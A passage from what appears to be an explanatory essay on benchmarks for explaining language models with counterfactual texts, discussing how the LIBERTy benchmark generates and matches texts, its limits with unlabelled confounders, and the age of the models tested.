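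When a concept changes, LIBERTy includes all the consequences that follow from its equations and GPT-4o's writing, but no others. Its texts are also easier to match than most real collections, because the program records every confounder and chooses the persona and template independently of the concepts. In real applications, an unlabelled trait may affect both a concept and the writing style, in which case matching on the labels would leave some confounding. Toker and colleagues defend the use of generated texts by pointing out that language models write a growing share of real texts.

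Most of the language models in these tests are old. Gat and colleagues explained BERT, two of its relatives and two versions of Llama 2, and they used the 2023 version of ChatGPT to rewrite the texts. The newest models that Toker and colleagues explained were GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, all from 2024. A current model would probably make fewer unwanted changes when it edits a review or a CV, but it still couldn't work out from James's interview which department he would have joined as a woman.
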